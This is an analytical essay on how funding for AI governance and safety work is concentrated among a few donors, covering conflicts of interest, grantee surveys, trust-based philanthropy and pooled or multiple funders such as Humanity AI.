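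Suppose a policy institute gets $400,000 a year from each of five funders. If each had a 10% chance of pulling out in a given year, for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing all five that year would be one in 100,000. If all five instead held mostly AI stock and would stop giving after a crash, a 10% chance of a crash would mean a 10% chance of losing them all. Real funders would probably cut their grants rather than end them. But if each halved its grant, the institute would still lose $1 million in the same year that similar groups were also looking for new donors.

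A crash in AI valuations would hurt some funders more than others. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mainly stock in one company, and the same is probably true of many Anthropic employees. Moskovitz made his first fortune at Facebook, and Pew and Packard do not obviously depend on AI start-ups. But large technology companies have also invested heavily in AI, so a crash could hurt even donors who never bought shares in Anthropic.

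FTX's collapse removed one large funder, while a crash in AI shares could weaken many at once. A crash would be less likely than FTX's collapse to lead to lawsuits against grantees over money they had already spent, because a fall in the value of its shares does not by itself make a foundation insolvent.

Keeping AI shares could still give donors more money when they most need it, because the shares will probably rise if AI advances quickly and the dangers grow. If AI disappoints, the shares will fall, but there will be less to worry about. Some donors call this mission hedging, and it is a reasonable strategy for a foundation that can keep its grants steady through bad years.

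Share prices follow expected profits, though, and these can fall while the danger from AI stays the same or grows. The money for scrutiny would then shrink even though the need for it had not. Investors might decide that AI companies had spent too much on data centres, while the companies' models remained as capable as before. A catastrophic accident might wipe out a company's value and make outside investigators more necessary. A price war could reduce AI companies' earnings while cheaper models spread further.

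### What the safeguards leave open

Moskovitz and Tuna gave up any personal profit from their stake in Anthropic, but the nonprofit that holds it can still make larger grants if the shares rise. If the nonprofit sold the shares, the size of its grants would no longer depend on Anthropic's share price. That would protect grantees from a crash, but the nonprofit would miss any later gains. A foundation that sold $1 billion of stock just before the price tripled would have $2 billion less to give away.

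Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, selling them also carries a legal risk. If a program officer heard about a grantee's unpublished findings on Anthropic and the foundation then sold shares, it could be trading on inside information. The foundation could avoid this by scheduling sales in advance. Selling shares would not affect personal ties, such as the marriage between Holden Karnofsky, a former leader of Open Philanthropy, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

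Recusal, where a person with a conflict of interest stays out of a decision, suits ties like that one. It does little when the foundation itself owns the shares, because every colleague who might take over the decision works for the same shareholder. Evaluators can also keep staff from assessing companies where their partners or close friends work. But in a field this small, strict recusal might leave nobody who understands the systems well enough to judge them.

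Disclosure is easy, and some evaluators already do it. METR promises to report any conflicts it cannot remove. Epoch AI publishes a list of its clients. The list includes xAI, for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic, for a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024. Readers can then be more careful with Epoch's comparisons of the two companies' models, but they still have to guess how much more. Disclosure also fails if donors keep part of the funding chain private, as Moskovitz and Tuna did when their spokesman would not name the nonprofit that holds their stake.

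METR's refusal of company money goes further, but it leaves gaps. An Anthropic employee cannot give to METR or tell someone else to, but could give to a pooled fund whose managers might then choose METR on their own. METR's rule does not clearly cover this, and METR already receives money from pooled funds such as Longview's. As Anthropic's staff give more, their share of such pools is likely to grow. METR could close the gap by asking each fund how much of its money comes from AI company staff, and refusing grants from funds where that amount exceeds some limit.

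The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies together with universities and civil society groups, accepts corporate gifts but does not let companies earmark them for particular projects. A company therefore cannot fund a flattering study while withholding money from a critical one. It can still stop giving, so a partnership that relied on a few large companies would have reason to avoid offending them.

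All of these safeguards leave the payer free to stop paying. One alternative is public money, and METR already gets some from Britain's AI Security Institute and through a contract with the European AI Office. Another is compulsory fees. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but national banks in America have to pay the fees that fund the agency supervising them. A bank that dislikes an inspection cannot withhold the fee or send the inspectors away. If AI companies had to pay for their evaluators on the same terms, the money would still come from AI, but the companies could less easily use it to influence the results.

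## What do foundations do to limit their own power over grantees, and does it work?

A foundation can limit its power over grantees while keeping the final decision on every grant. It can commit money for longer, ask for less paperwork, explain its choices, disclose its staff's friendships with grantees and let grantees criticise it anonymously. Many funders call a mixture of long unrestricted grants, light paperwork and frank conversation "trust-based philanthropy". AI governance funders use these practices unevenly, and most of the evidence on whether they work comes from the Ford Foundation.

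### Longer grants with fewer conditions

A grantee with a one-year project grant has to spend the money as agreed and soon has to ask for more. An unrestricted grant removes the first constraint, and a multi-year grant postpones the second. If a funder renews 80% of its one-year grants, a hypothetical policy institute would have a 41% chance of getting the four renewals it needs to stay funded into a fifth year. With a five-year grant, it could publish something in the second year that the funder disliked and still pay its staff in the fourth.

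Ford launched BUILD in 2016 to give social justice groups five years of general operating support, plus money to strengthen their management and finances. It commissioned an outside evaluation of the programme. *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the 289 groups that had received a first grant between 2016 and 2019. Of the 110 that gave complete answers, 83% said BUILD had helped them achieve their mission "to a large extent".

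Some grantees said they had real freedom. Fundar, a Mexican group that promotes citizen participation, used the money to support the families of 43 students who disappeared in 2014, a case outside its previous work. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund built up a reserve, which helped it keep its staff when other organisations were making cuts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Such a reserve also makes a grantee less dependent on its funder.

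The evaluation had no control group, and the evaluators could not separate BUILD's effects from those of other unrestricted grants. The groups also judged their own success, and they were reporting to evaluators their funder had hired. Only a few participants, such as Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance, work mainly on technology, so the results are indirect evidence about AI groups.

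BUILD did much less to reduce Ford's power over renewals. A five-year grant makes refusals rarer, but the grantee loses more when one comes. BUILD's staff aimed to discuss the future with each grantee at least a year before the first grant ended. Yet in early 2024 a quarter of the grantees surveyed did not know whether Ford would fund them again. Among those that had started in 2019, whose grants were about to end, 56% did not know. Program officers had not clearly documented why some groups received a second grant, and Ford's offices did not appear to share criteria. One grantee had expected a renewal and said nobody had warned it that Ford might refuse.

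It is also unclear how much of Ford's money is unrestricted. *Learning from Grantee Feedback* (Athayde-Rizzaro and Rothenberg, 2024), written by two Ford staff members, reports that general or core support made up more than 80% of grants, up from 30% in 2016. But only 51% of grantees described their funding as unrestricted in the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Ford Foundation 2024 Grantee Perception Report* (2025). Ford may count flexible support for a programme as core support, while grantees consider it restricted to that programme. The grantees' figure is the better guide to how free they feel, and it is still well above the 29% reported for the average funder.

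Funders of catastrophic-risk work also make long grants, such as the three-year grant recommended for Epoch AI. But Open Philanthropy's first governance grants were short, and it was cautious about giving unrestricted money to unproven groups, so grantees had the least freedom when they were new and depended most on their funder.

Project grants can also weaken a grantee if they don't cover all its costs. Since January 2023, Ford has promised to add at least 25% to the direct costs of eligible projects for overheads such as rent and accounting. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a typical limit of 15% for organisations other than universities. On a project with direct costs of $500,000, a think tank would get at least $125,000 for overheads from Ford and usually no more than $75,000 from Coefficient. If its overheads were $125,000, a think tank funded by Coefficient would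 have to cover the other $50,000 from other income or its reserves.

Ford's promise has not solved the problem. In 2024, 38% of its project grantees said the grant did not cover the full cost of the work, up from 35% in 2022. Some of the grants in the 2024 figure probably began before the new rule.

### Lighter applications and reports

Paperwork helps a dominant funder keep its position, because a small group busy reporting to one foundation has less time to approach others. The median time Ford's grantees spent on its requirements over the life of a grant fell from 75 hours in 2012 to 50 in 2024, although the median grant grew from $230,000 to $300,000. According to Athayde-Rizzaro and Rothenberg, Ford replaced several application forms with one and stopped asking questions merely out of curiosity.

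Grantees of the median funder in the Center's data spend only 27 hours per grant, but their grants are less than half as large as Ford's. Coefficient estimates that a full governance proposal takes two to six hours. This estimate isn't comparable with Ford's figure, because it covers only the proposal, while Ford's comes from grantees and covers everything from the application to the last report.

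Less paperwork can also mean less contact. In 2014, 35% of Ford's grantees heard from their program officer at least monthly, but by 2024 only 17% did. Of the 516 suggestions from Ford's grantees that the Center for Effective Philanthropy sorted, 40 were for more frequent or substantive contact and only two were for less pressure on applicants. More contact would also give Ford more chances to steer its grantees' work.

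Reports can be useful if someone reads them. Athayde-Rizzaro and Rothenberg observe that grantees often don't mind writing reports but dislike "sending them into the ether". In *Collective Learning in Philanthropy*, Kimber, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) want foundations to use reports to build trust, and argue that traditional reports often sideline what nonprofit staff know. If a funder reads a report and replies, the grantee can correct the funder's assumptions before the funder decides on renewal.

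Frank conversation is the hardest part of trust-based philanthropy to measure. Johnson and Shevin (2025), in *How Philanthropy Can Use the “AI Moment” to Build More Just Futures*, argue that if nobody mentions the imbalance of power, grantees perform for their funder instead of raising real problems. Shevin used to manage a technology fund at the Ford Foundation. They also think some funders now hesitate to ask hard questions after years of complaints about overstepping. They draw on experience and examples, and do not test whether naming the imbalance makes grantees more honest.

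One of Johnson and Shevin's examples suggests that a foundation can listen to its critics and still fund other work. The Twin Cities Innovation Alliance, a community group in Minnesota, helped stop a philanthropically funded plan to predict which children might come into contact with the police, and won local people a lasting role in such decisions. Johnson and Shevin report that funders have since shown little interest in spreading the group's methods, although they continue to pay for "positive use cases for AI".

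### Published grants and private ties

A public list of grants shows newcomers what a funder pays for and lets everyone else see which groups depend on its money. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants in databases but withholds some when publication could endanger people, for instance in a hostile political environment. That exception is reasonable, but outsiders can't check how often Coefficient uses it.

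Davis, writing for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explained that staff had once assumed they would publish an in-depth review of how each grant performed. They changed course partly because of their "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failures in return for a few great successes and puts less weight on holding each grantee to account. This spares grantees a public verdict on every failure, but gives less evidence to other donors who might replace Coefficient's money.

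Lists of grants also reveal little about refusals. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports that the fund received a record 325 proposals and gave out €2.4 million in 2025, and that it wanted groups with diverse and complementary approaches. That gives a rejected group only a hint of why it was turned down. A foundation could tell applicants much more with little effort by publishing how many proposals it refused for each reason, such as scope, quality or lack of money.

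A program officer may also favour a friend without noticing. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many Coefficient staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. Everyone who investigates grants must keep a list of relevant relationships, including those with relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and update it at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers then recommend what to do about each conflict. The investigator may only have to tell the people who approve the grant, may need an independent reviewer, or may have to withdraw from the case.

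Some other foundations have stricter written rules. The Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) bars directors, advisers and staff from any decision in which they have a conflict. The MacArthur Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest* rules require its general counsel to give the board's audit committee an annual report of every transaction that involved a conflict. Coefficient's flexible approach suits a small field better, but it relies on the judgement of colleagues who may know the applicant too.

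Open Philanthropy disclosed some of these relationships in its public grant write-ups until August 2017, when it generally stopped and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Nobody should have to disclose a romance publicly, but Open Philanthropy could have published how many of its grants involved a close tie and how often the investigator withdrew, without naming anyone.

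It is not known whether such rules change decisions. A foundation could find out by removing names from a sample of proposals, asking outsiders to score them, and checking whether applicants with ties to its staff won more money than others with the same score. Rules for staff also do not cover the foundation's own investments, such as the small stake in Anthropic that Ford and Omidyar Network took, according to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*.

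### How the Grantee Perception Report works

Anonymous surveys are meant to let grantees complain without risking their next grant. The best known among large foundations is the Center for Effective Philanthropy's Grantee Perception Report. A foundation gives the Center contact details for all its grantees from a particular year. The Center asks them to rate the foundation, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7, and to comment in their own words.

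The Center gives a foundation average ratings instead of individual answers. It withholds ratings from groups of fewer than seven respondents and cuts comments that could identify someone. It compares each average with those of more than 350 other funders, drawn from over 60,000 responses. For its 2024 survey, Ford also chose 13 large foundations, including itself, MacArthur, Hewlett and Packard, for closer comparison. The Center invited 3,491 of Ford's grantees, and 54% answered.

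Grantee ratings need to be compared across funders because nearly every foundation gets high marks. Ford's grantees rated their comfort in approaching it with a problem at 6.22 out of 7, but that put Ford at only the 36th percentile, with about two thirds of funders scoring higher. Its score for responsiveness, 6.20, was at the 25th percentile.

The table compares Ford with Luminate, a funder that was once part of Omidyar Network, using figures from the Ford report and the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Luminate 2023 Grantee Perception Report*.

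| What grantees rated | Ford, 2024 | Luminate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on their field | 6.14 (80th percentile) | 5.80 (41st) |
| Impact on their organisation | 6.45 (77th) | 6.37 (72nd) |
| Impact on their community | 5.63 (38th) | 5.42 (29th) |
| Comfort in raising a problem | 6.22 (36th) | 6.45 (77th) |

Compared with Luminate's grantees, Ford's think their funder has more influence on their fields but feel less able to bring it bad news. This fits the idea that influence makes a funder harder to approach, but two foundations are far too few to establish a pattern.

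Ford does well on the Center's question closest to anticipatory compliance, which is how much pressure grantees felt to change their priorities to get funding. Its score, where 1 means no pressure, fell from 2.37 in 2014 to 1.95 in 2024, lower than the scores of about three quarters of funders. This is moderately good evidence that few of Ford's grantees feel pressure, although a group that shares Ford's priorities, or has already adapted to them, would not feel any.

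Other funders active in AI have published less detail. The Hewlett Foundation's *Grantee Feedback* page reports that the foundation's 2024 ratings were often in the top quarter. In *Grantee Survey Results Guide Improved Foundation Communications and Operations* (2017), the MacArthur Foundation admitted that grantees had been confused about which areas it was leaving, and promised to write to them twice a year. MacArthur had last commissioned the survey nine years earlier, so a grantee could have waited years to raise a complaint through it.

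Open Philanthropy has preferred to run its own periodic anonymous survey. This lets its staff ask exactly what they want to know, but they can't compare the results with other funders' as they could with the Center's survey. If Open Philanthropy's average for comfort were also 6.22, the staff might be pleased, not knowing that the score was below the median in the Center's data.

Low ratings don't force a foundation to change. Ford received disappointing results in four surveys between 2008 and 2017, often scoring in the bottom third for its relationships with grantees, before it made a determined effort to improve. Its scores rose markedly in the 2020 survey, but Ford had also introduced BUILD and simpler forms by then, so the improvement can't be credited to the surveys alone. The Center has reported that foundations that repeat the survey make changes (Buteau 2011, *New Analysis Shows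 Foundations’ Grantee Perception Report Results Improving*), but foundations that pay for a second survey are probably more willing to change in the first place.

The Center is also close to the foundations it assesses. Buchanan, Bolduc and Huang, in *Turning the Table on Assessment*, disclosed that Hewlett began funding the Center six months after receiving its own results, and said that the Center treats funders and non-funders alike. The Ford Foundation's *In Our Grantee Perception Report, There’s Room for Improvement* disclosed that a member of Ford's staff sat on the Center's board. The Center still gave Ford plenty of poor marks, and these ties don't make its numbers wrong. But not every foundation publishes its report, as *What Do Nonprofits Really Think about the Packard Foundation?* points out, so the public results may well favour foundations with good results.

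### Why anonymous answers can still flatter

Grantees may not trust the promise of anonymity. If a foundation supports nine groups that work on AI and one of them complains about a cancelled workshop, the program officer may guess who wrote the comment even after the Center has removed the name. In Ford's survey, 81% of respondents still had a grant from Ford, so most had funding to lose. Others may give favorable answers because they are grateful, or because they want to help a program officer they like look good to the foundation's leaders.

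The Center for Effective Philanthropy (2020) recognises that receiving money is pleasant and that grantees overwhelmingly use the positive end of the scale. It relies on comparison with other funders to correct for this, which works if grantees of every funder exaggerate by about the same amount. But grantees who depend more on their funder may exaggerate more, which would make that funder look better. Suppose two foundations both deserve a 5.7 for approachability. Grantees of the first have plenty of other donors and add 0.4 out of politeness, while those of the second depend on it heavily and add 0.7. The first would score 6.1, in the bottom quarter of funders, and the second 6.4, well above the median.

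This is a serious problem for AI safety, where one funder supplies most of the money. The median Ford grant covers 11% of the grantee's annual budget, which is almost three times the share for the median funder but far below the 70% in the policy institute example. A group that would survive without Ford can safely be honest about it. Coefficient's largest grantees might give equally good ratings because they fear losing their funding.

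In the BUILD evaluation, 91% of the 32 groups that had won a second BUILD grant said the programme had contributed to their mission to a large extent, compared with 77% of the 26 groups still waiting to hear about further funding. If grantees flattered funders mainly for fear of losing money, one might expect the waiting groups to have given more praise. But only three or four organisations account for the gap, and program officers may have been slower to decide about groups that had achieved less.

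Grantees without further funding, or without a clear answer about it, also rated their program officer's influence less favourably. Disappointment may have biased their answers, or they may have felt freer to be frank. A foundation could learn more by surveying former grantees again several years later, once their disappointment and hope of another grant have faded.

Grantee surveys usually leave out rejected applicants. The Center offers a separate survey for applicants, and the Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Grantee and Applicant Perception Report (2025)* (2026) combines the two. GiveWell (2025), a charity evaluator, took a similar approach in its first anonymous survey, inviting 55 people who had been through a grant investigation. The 32 replies were enough to identify common complaints but too few to compare small groups reliably.

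Even a survey of applicants would miss most of the people Ford leaves out, because Ford makes 98% of its grants by invitation. A researcher would have to start from an independent list of organisations in the field and ask each one which funders it had tried to reach and what happened.

The survey also focuses more on how a foundation treats its grantees than on who sets its agenda. In 2024, 53% of Ford's grantees said they had no chance to contribute to the strategy of the programme that funded them. A grantee can find its programme officer prompt, honest and kind, and still have no say in whether Ford funds work on welfare algorithms next year.

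Some rules that limit a foundation's power also lower its ratings from grantees. Hewlett limits how long program officers can stay, which should prevent one person from controlling access to a field for decades. But the Hewlett Foundation's *Grantee Perceptions* reports that grantees whose program officer had left rated its communication as less clear. A Ford grantee understood the reason for Ford's eight-year limit but found the changes "confusing and anxiety-producing". A foundation that aimed only to raise its ratings might drop a rule that protects the field.

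### Evaluation and self-criticism

Ford hires consultants to evaluate each group of related grants every four or five years. These consultants can examine evidence that a grantee survey leaves out. But an evaluation limits a funder's power only if people outside the foundation can read the results and act on them. Only 27% of Ford's grantees knew about the evaluation, so most were unlikely to use the findings to challenge Ford's strategy.

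Omidyar Network has published lessons from its own AI work in *Philanthropy as Risk Capital* (Sabarre, Bennett and Chavez-Varela, 2025, *The Foundation Review*). Sabarre and colleagues drew on an evaluation of a programme named The Tech We Want, consultations with 29 outsiders, and early experience with a set of generative AI grants. They concluded that funders can make public-interest work on AI less risky for others by building trust-based partnerships, supporting shared infrastructure and helping to change public narratives. They also want foundations to share lessons openly and signal what works.

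This is Omidyar Network's account of itself, and its advice could increase the foundation's power as well as limit it. When a large foundation shares its lessons, it helps grantees and other donors judge for themselves, but by signaling what works it also gives legitimacy to some groups and withholds it from others. It would be a better check on Omidyar Network if the people it consulted published their own advice, so that readers could see what it accepted and what it ignored.

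*Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly*, which Coefficient published when it was called Open Philanthropy, admits that its staff get little pushback by default. It also says that when staff tell grantees an activity would be good, the grantees occasionally return with a major proposal for it, even when they have good reasons to think it's a bad idea. This is some of the strongest evidence that people change their plans to suit this funder, because the admission reflects badly on it. But the account covers all of the funder's fields and gives no numbers for AI.

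To get honest answers, the guidance suggests that program officers volunteer criticisms of their own work and ask what a grantee would say about it when complaining by the water cooler. They should also look for people who are naturally blunt or "too powerful to care what we think". When possible, they should change something in response, so that critics feel rewarded.

Other parts of the guidance limit what staff say to applicants. Staff need approval before they express "strong interest" in a proposal, because applicants may put weeks of work into an idea after a casual compliment. They should also make clear when a suggestion is only a passing thought. These rules protect applicants from false hope but leave them unsure what staff think, and a group that badly needs the money may try to read meaning into what staff don't say.

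One reader proposed that Open Philanthropy pay a prize to grantees who changed its mind about something important. The organisation replied that such rewards would be a lot of work to get right. A prize would at least give grantees a financial reason to be candid, though they might invent disagreements to win it. Another reader suggested an intermediary between funders and grantees. When someone answered that Open Philanthropy already filled that role, the reader objected that a funder cannot also be the neutral party. Program officers can be sincere and well trained, but grantees know that the officers asking them for criticism also write the grant recommendations.

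Coefficient also reports on itself in annual reviews. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, its chief executive, Berger (2026), recalled that the organisation had set out to prepare for larger giving and wrote, "I honestly think we crushed it". Pride is natural in an annual letter, and Coefficient has admitted errors elsewhere, as in its 2025 appeal for more funders. But in both cases it chose which mistakes to discuss, and a former grantee might have chosen others.

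### Promises a foundation can take back

Almost all these practices are voluntary. Political theorists object that large foundations can change society from outside democratic institutions, pursue their donors' ideas of the good, and answer to hardly anyone whose lives they affect. By this argument, even a considerate foundation is unaccountable, because its consideration depends on who runs it. Similar complaints apply to AI companies, which build their own values into models that millions of people use. A group that criticizes a company on these grounds may hear the same criticism of its funder.

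Foundations sometimes take back their promises. Open Philanthropy stopped publishing its staff's ties to grantees and didn't need anyone's permission to do so. Ford ended the BUILD evaluation after the first phase of data collection, on the grounds that the findings were already clear and its leadership was about to change. The share of Ford's grantees with multi-year grants fell from 81% in 2022 to 74% in 2024. Each decision may have been sensible, but grantees had no vote on any of them.

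Foundations can also tighten their rules. Open Philanthropy's 2025 summary of its conflict rules had no section on board service, while Coefficient's current one discourages staff from joining grantees' boards. Coefficient added this voluntarily, and no outsider could stop it from removing it.

Defenders of foundations answer that foundations are useful because they are independent. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that the freedom to take risks is "one of philanthropy's most underused, structural advantages", and pointed out that governments have to justify their decisions to voters. The Garland Fund's support for lawsuits against segregated schools fits this argument, since few American politicians in 1930 could have won an election by promising to pay for them. Work on catastrophic AI risk also looked eccentric to most people when private donors began to fund it.

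The reply is a strong argument against letting voters approve every grant, but a much weaker one against explaining refusals, publishing statistics on conflicts of interest or giving grantees a year's notice, since a foundation could do all three and still fund unpopular causes. Sharing decisions with other funders or with communities would limit the foundation's power more, but would also reduce the independence Tuna values.

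A foundation can also make some of its promises binding. It can change a policy on its website at any time, but a signed agreement to pay for five years is much harder to escape, and a solvent donor would find it harder still to take back money it has already paid. The agreement could also require notice of non-renewal. If Ford had written BUILD's one-year goal for such notice into its contracts, the groups still waiting in early 2024 could have demanded an answer.

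## Does spreading grant decisions across more people and funders reduce the imbalance?

A foundation that gives long grants and invites complaints still decides by itself who gets its money. Sharing that decision among more people and funders could give applicants a second chance and make grantees less afraid of one program officer. There are four main ways to do this. Donors can create more large funders. Several foundations can make grants jointly from a pooled fund. In regranting, a donor gives other people budgets and lets them choose the grants. In participatory grantmaking, people affected by the work vote on who receives the money.

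| Design | Who decides | Who can veto a grant | Separate chances for an applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More large funders | Each funder's staff and donors | Each funder, over its own money only | One per funder, fewer if they share advice |
| Pooled fund | A joint committee or the fund's staff | The committee, over all the pooled money | One, plus any members that also give separately |
| Regranting | Each regrantor, within a budget | The donor or the platform, if they keep that right | One per regrantor with money left |
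| Community vote | People affected by the work | Often the foundation that supplies the money | One, from judges with different experience |

Having more large funders would do the most for grantees' independence, because a grantee that lost one funder could turn to another. Other ways of spreading grant decisions mainly change who judges applications, and the money often still comes from the same donors.

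### Five separate decisions or one joint decision

Suppose a group has an unusual proposal, such as a study of how AI could help small island states negotiate fishing treaties, and each of five funders has a 20% chance of liking it. If the group applies to all five and they judge it independently, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one grant. If the five funders pool their money and a grant needs the support of three of their five representatives, the chance falls to 6%.

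A conventional proposal's chance of funding falls less, from 99% to 68% if each funder has a 60% chance of liking it. A pool that votes by majority therefore favours work that most funders already understand.

The pool can still make as many grants as its members did separately, and it won't fund the same group five times by accident. But one refusal cuts a group off from all five funders' money. The members could avoid this by letting any one representative approve a grant, which would bring the unusual proposal's chance back to 67%.

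### The case for a second Coefficient Giving

In July 2026 Jack Lewars asked whether it would be better for Coefficient Giving to double in size or for a second funder of the same size to appear. He chose the second funder and described five problems with relying on a single funder.

A single program officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether a grantee survives, so grantees plan around what the funder will think. A few staff members' blind spots become the whole field's. A scandal or loss of assets at one funder would hurt all its grantees. No funder suits every kind of grant, because a $100,000 start-up grant needs a quick decision and a $100 million grant needs much more checking. Smaller organisations also tend to follow the dominant funder's view of which causes and groups deserve attention.

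Coefficient has admitted that it was slow to expand its technical safety funding, which supports the point about blind spots. The point about grant sizes is weaker for AI, because Lewars's example of small organisations waiting too long comes from GiveWell, and Coefficient has approved $10 million for an AI institute in 12 days.

Lewars also doubts that the existing funders could spend the new AI wealth. GiveWell and Coefficient together gave about $1.4 billion last year, and he is sceptical that any large organisation can more than double its grants in a year. Even if both doubled their grants every year, they would need about four years to give away $37 billion, and longer if they also maintained their current giving.

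Lewars's historical example is Warren Buffett, who in 2006 pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of building his own. Many people praised Buffett for putting impact before ego. Lewars thinks a second foundation of similar size would have been better, and notes that Buffett has since left the Gates Foundation out of his legacy and, in 2026, out of his mid-year gifts. Lewars doesn't claim that worries about concentrated power were Buffett's main reason for the change, so the example is weak evidence for his argument.

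### What a second funder would cost

Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation might hire them away from an existing one. The same people, probably with the same opinions, would then judge applicants. Lewars answers that there is talent elsewhere, including among the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. Many of them know how to assess a project and manage a budget, but few will know much about AI policy, so a new AI funder would need time to train them.

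Lewars accepts that less experienced foundations would make worse grants at first. Separate organisations would also duplicate some work, and two funders might each make a large grant to the same group without knowing about the other's. A slow start is a serious drawback for a donor who expects very powerful AI within a few years, because the new funder might become good at its job too late.

His interest as an adviser to donors matters most in this part of the argument. The donors he advises give up to nine figures a year, and he recommends, among other things, scaling up mid-sized funds. His own fund, which works on global health, gives about $3 million a year, and he would like it to reach $50 million to $100 million. The arithmetic about independent chances doesn't depend on who presents it, but his judgement that the long-term benefits outweigh the early mistakes deserves more caution.

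### When one funder is enough to do harm

The most worrying objection to adding funders is the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether something happens, even if everyone else thinks it is a bad idea. Having more funders therefore makes it more likely that one of them will back a harmful project.

Suppose a group wants to frighten politicians by publishing detailed advice that an AI model gave about making a pathogen. If each funder independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking this is a good idea, the project's chance of getting money is 10% with one funder, 19% with two, 41% with five, and 79% with fifteen.

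Lewars takes the objection seriously but expects fewer than fifteen new funders of comparable size, and argues that a small number is much safer than hundreds. That is true, but in this example the risk is already severe with fifteen. The objection only slightly weakens his case for two funders, though it is a much stronger argument against a field where every co-founder of an AI company has a foundation.

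He also points out that the researchers who described the curse recommended that people in this position give weight to one another's reluctance and share information carefully, not that they hand power to a single decision-maker. He reasons that funders who share information are hardly acting alone, and that a single funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

But funders who consult one another are also less independent. If all five funders deferred to the group's opinion, the study of fishing treaties would lose most of the advantage of having separate funders. They could preserve that advantage by consulting one another only about projects that might do lasting harm. Most AI governance grants are not for such projects. A poor report on government software contracts wastes money but is unlikely to endanger anyone.

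### Humanity AI's ten foundations

Public-interest technology funders have mostly spread grant decisions by working together. Humanity AI began in October 2025, when ten foundations committed $500 million over five years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). The ten are Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Packard and Siegel. Each must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the arts, work and personal security. They coordinate their own grants and pay into a joint fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages.

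The joint fund announced its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for each of ten organisations and $3 million for AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society. AI Civics will bring people together in libraries to discuss how communities can have a say over AI. These grants total $8 million, and the partners set aside another $10 million for an open call.

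The ten organisations do different kinds of work. The AI Now Institute studies how to hold companies and governments accountable, the Center for Democracy and Technology lobbies for civil rights, and the Pulitzer Center trains journalists. Student Defense is writing guidance for colleges with few resources, and Kinfolk Tech uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. The others are the Council on Foreign Relations, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Partnership on AI, TechEquity and the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice.

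None of the grant descriptions mentions extreme risks from advanced AI, tests of the most capable models, or research on controlling them. The Council on Foreign Relations and the Partnership on AI could cover some of this, but nobody received a grant specifically for it. A researcher who studies AI takeover would gain nothing from having ten foundations involved instead of one. The same would be true of a researcher on welfare algorithms who applied to ten catastrophic-risk funders.

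The first round also favoured groups with established reputations. Ford Foundation described every recipient as already able to shape the conversation on AI, and did not explain in its announcement how the partners had chosen them. The identical $500,000 grants suggest that the partners did not fit the amounts closely to each recipient's needs, since that sum matters much less to the Council on Foreign Relations than to a small nonprofit.

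Humanity AI (2026) launched the open call in September to reach different people. It offered each project $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, so the $10 million could pay for 10 to 133 projects. Where feasible, recipients would get the money at the start, which makes it harder for the funders to punish them later. Individuals could apply if a charity agreed to receive the money for them.

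Humanity AI's call covered education, work, and arts and culture, but not democracy or security as separate areas. It also excluded projects that mainly taught people to use AI, promoted particular AI tools, or did research without community action. For example, a lone academic could not ask for money only to measure the effects of workplace surveillance, though a union could ask for money to negotiate rules on it.

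Applications closed on 21 October 2026, so it is too early to judge whether newcomers will do better than they did in the first round. Competition may be fierce. A consortium of nuclear policy funders received nearly 500 applications for its first open call and made 12 grants, or about one for every 40 applications, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026).

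For now, the joint fund has little power to shut anyone out of funding. The $18 million is less than 4% of the $500 million commitment, and the partners still make their own grants. If they moved most of their AI money into the joint fund, a refusal from it would matter far more.

### What European grantees told their pooled fund

The European AI & Society Fund has pooled money since 2020. According to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, it has awarded €13.6 million to groups in 27 countries, and 18 partners contributed €10 million over a recent 18-month period.

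In early 2023 the European AI & Society Fund surveyed its grantees and interviewed 11 European foundations that were not yet partners. Its report, *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe* (2023), says that two thirds of grantees also received money directly from at least one of the fund's partners. A grantee that annoyed one of those partners could therefore put two sources of income at risk. Grantees relied especially on the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate for core funding, and several worried about strategy reviews under way at some of these foundations.

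The fund promised to keep the answers from its partners, because grantees feared that discussing their finances openly would hurt their chances of funding. So pooling had not removed the fear of offending funders, even among groups that a joint fund had chosen. But the survey was voluntary and had no set format, so it can't show how much of a typical grantee's income was at risk. The fund also has an interest in showing that the field needs more money.

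Grantees named 41 philanthropic funders that already supported them, which is more variety than most groups working on catastrophic risk could find. They often struggled to get introduced to foundations that accept applications only by invitation. The fund had started suggesting suitable groups to partners looking for new grantees. This helps the groups it knows, but a group it has turned down may miss both the grant and the introduction.

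The best argument for pooling comes from the interviews with foundations. Foundations usually began to fund work on AI because one trustee or programme manager pushed for it, and many other foundations thought the subject too technical for their staff. One programme manager saw AI spreading extremism among young immigrants but did not expect to persuade the foundation's leaders to fund work on it. A pooled fund can supply the expertise these foundations lack. If a foundation would otherwise have given nothing, applicants do not lose a separate chance of funding when it pools its money.

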